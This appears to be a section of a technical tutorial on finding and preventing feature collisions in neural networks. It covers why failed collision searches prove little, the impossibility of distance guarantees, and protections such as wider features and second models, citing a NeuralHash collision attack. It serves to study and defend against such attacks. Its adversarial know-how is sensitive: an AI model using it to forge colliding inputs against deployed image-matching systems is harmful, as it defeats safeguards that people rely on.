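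**Random restarts** help show whether a result depends on one lucky or unlucky start. If 100 independent starts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such starts succeed. But if 1% of starts succeed, all 100 would still fail 37% of the time. The 3% bound applies only to the search method used and the way the starts were chosen.

A plain-gradient baseline, run from the same starting points with the same amount of computation, shows whether the linearised step made a difference. If the baseline finds pairs that are just as close, the collisions are still real, but they aren't evidence that the linearised step helps.

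**Higher precision** rules out rounding errors in both the search and the final measurement. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how floating-point errors distort gradients. It rescales the loss to reduce these errors and reports stronger attacks on three image datasets. If a search succeeds only in higher precision, numerical errors caused it to fail in lower precision.

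**Testing a collision on a second network** shows whether it is specific to one model. Other networks often failed to recognise Feather and colleagues' metamers, but they recognised more of those from adversarially trained networks. Metamers from an ordinary speech network also transferred better than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Feather and colleagues suggest that this may be because all their speech networks share a fixed first stage that imitates the inner ear.

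The speech result shows why the choice of the second network matters. For example, two image classifiers may both begin by shrinking photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. If two large photographs shrink to the same small image, they collide in both networks, however much the networks differ after that step.

### Why a failed search proves little

A continuous network with fewer features than real inputs must have collisions, so a failed search can't show that there are none. When a search succeeds, the convergence certificate can prove that an exact collision lies near the final point. No similar test can use a failed search to prove that a network has no collisions.

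Research on adversarial examples includes many searches that failed even though solutions existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences from a machine-learning conference. These defences seemed to resist gradient-based attacks, but some had missing or incorrect gradients, some used randomness, and some had gradients that vanished or exploded. Adapted attacks broke six of the defences completely and one partially.

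A collision search can fail for the same reasons. Suppose the preprocessing rounds each pixel value down to a multiple of 8. The derivative of the rounding is zero wherever it exists, so automatic differentiation gives $J = 0$ and the search can't take a step. Yet every 784-pixel image shares its features with at least $8^{784} - 1$ others, because changes within a block of eight brightness levels have no effect. To search for pairs that differ more, we can leave out the rounding when we compute derivatives, as Madden and colleagues did.

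A poor starting point can make the search fail even without preprocessing. In the tanh example, an undamped step from $(3, 1.5)$ ended where the computed derivatives were exactly zero, although a line of exact collisions runs through $x_0$.

After the 2018 study, many researchers used five warning signs to check whether a defence's gradients were misleading. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) use a counterexample to show that a defence can pass this test and still have misleading gradients.

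*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another problem that the five signs miss: one term of the loss dominates and pulls the search in a poor direction. This could happen in a collision search if a term that rewards distance from $x_0$ outweighs the term that matches the features. The search would then keep moving away from $x_0$ without bringing the residual to zero.

A search may also fail because of an error in its code. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) lists implementation errors and lack of convergence among the ways an attack can fail, and reports that one implementation error affected many widely used attacks. It gives a measurable sign and a remedy for each failure.

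We can test a collision search on problems with known answers. If we start very close to $x_0$ and set no minimum distance, the search should reduce the residual almost to zero. If it can't, the derivatives or the code are probably wrong. A harder test is a network with a planted collision. If the search misses the planted pair, we learn very little about another network when the search fails to find a close pair there.

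### Why compression rules out a distance guarantee

A mathematical guarantee could settle what a failed search can't. Ideally, there would be a number $\alpha > 0$ such that

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \ge \alpha\|x - y\|$$

for every two inputs in some region. If $f$ has fewer features than inputs and the region is an open set of real inputs, no such $\alpha$ exists.

To see this for a smooth network, we can take any point $x$ in the region. The Jacobian there has $m$ rows and $n > m$ columns, so some vector $t$ of length 1 satisfies $Jt = 0$. By the definition of the derivative,

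$$\frac{\|f(x + ht) - f(x)\|}{h} \;\to\; \|Jt\| = 0 \quad \text{as } h \to 0.$$

For small enough $h$, the point $x + ht$ is still in the region and the ratio is below $\alpha$, which contradicts the guarantee. The argument also works for ReLU networks, because they are differentiable at almost every point. Adding features in later layers doesn't help if all their input passes through an earlier layer with fewer than $n$ units, because the Jacobian of the whole network still has a null space.

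The pairs in this proof are extremely close together, but a guarantee that covers only inputs at least $D$ apart also fails if the region contains a solid ball of diameter $D$. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, two opposite points on the ball's surface have identical features.

A guarantee is still possible for smaller sets, such as a finite list of inputs or a surface with at most $m$ dimensions. Natural photographs may lie close to such a surface, but a search can move off it.

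### Comparing the protections

Collisions are a practical concern. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al.) demonstrated them for NeuralHash, an image-matching network that Apple had shipped with macOS, although the scanning system built around it wasn't yet in production. The table compares four ways to make collisions rarer or harder to find.

| Protection | What is proved | Cost | What remains possible |
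|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-Lipschitz layers throughout | A minimum feature distance for every input distance | No layer can compress its input | Near-collisions, if the minimum is tiny |
| Wider features | Some sufficiently wide random layers have no collisions | More memory and computation | Collisions in trained or later layers |
| Independent second model | Nothing in general | Roughly twice the computation | Pairs that collide in both models |
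| Whole-number inputs | Close pairs are hard to find in certain random networks, under lattice assumptions | A restricted architecture | Close pairs still exist, and the maker can plant some |

**Bi-Lipschitz layers** give the strongest guarantee, but it weakens with every layer, as in the backdoored networks. After three layers of leaky ReLU with $c = 0.01$, two images 2,000 apart might have features only 0.002 apart, even if the weight matrices preserve distances. A larger $c$ strengthens the guarantee but makes the network closer to linear.

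The layers must also be at least as wide as the input. For a colour image with 150,528 numbers, a single fully connected layer would need about 22.7 billion weights. Ordinary ResNets avoid this by compressing the input, so they can't preserve all distances. Smith and colleagues claim only that they approximately preserve distances for the low-frequency part of an image.

Even a valid proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because the program rounds numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploited rounding errors to find adversarial examples at distances where a certificate had ruled them out, both for linear models and for a neural network. It proposes using interval arithmetic to bound the rounding error. A distance guarantee for features must also account for this error, especially if $\alpha$ is very small.

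**Wider features** help most against collisions between clearly different inputs. In their 2025 paper, Benedetti and colleagues calculate how wide a random layer must be if its inputs and outputs are $+1$ or $-1$ and its activation function is a very rapid square wave. Pairs that differ in a fraction $p$ of their entries almost certainly disappear once

$$\frac mn > 1 + \frac{-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)}{\log 2}.$$

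This gives the earlier threshold of 2 for $p = \tfrac12$ and 1.29 for $p = 0.05$. With a slower wave, the threshold grows without limit as the two inputs become more alike. To remove pairs that differ in only a few entries, $m/n$ has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. These pairs matter for a hash function, but much less for a system that only has to tell different pictures apart.

If a network has at least as many features as real-valued input dimensions, the proof that collisions must exist no longer applies, but collisions may still exist. A ReLU layer can avoid them only if it has at least twice as many units as input dimensions, and even then training could produce weights that map different inputs to the same output.

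**A second model** works well against colliding pairs that someone found using only the first. If they know both models, the second only adds equations to the search. Two models with $m$ features each are equivalent to one model with $2m$ features, so the search can stack their Jacobians. With 2,048 features per model, adding the second normally reduces the dimension of the surface of colliding images from 148,480 to 146,432, which leaves plenty of room for joint collisions. Keeping the second model secret makes the search harder but doesn't prove that the system is secure.

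**Whole-number inputs** cost little for image files, which already use them. They prevent the simplest attack, which adds a real null-space vector, but they don't make close pairs disappear. Suppose that each of the $n$ inputs has $k$ possible values, from 0 to $k - 1$, that $f$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $\beta$, and that the features of any two different inputs are at least $\alpha$ apart. The counting argument used earlier for prompts then gives

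$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \le \frac{\sqrt n\,(k-1)}{k^{n/m} - 1}.$$

For 784 pixels, 256 features and 256 brightness levels, the limit on $\alpha/\beta$ is about 0.0003. For the colour image with 2,048 features, it is about $10^{-172}$. Benedetti and colleagues point out that if the outputs are binary as well and $m < n$, exact collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs.

Whole-number inputs therefore protect a network only by making close pairs hard to find, and researchers have evidence of this only for special random networks. The system also has to enforce the restriction, because if it accepts arrays of real numbers, anyone can skip the image file and use a null-space vector directly.
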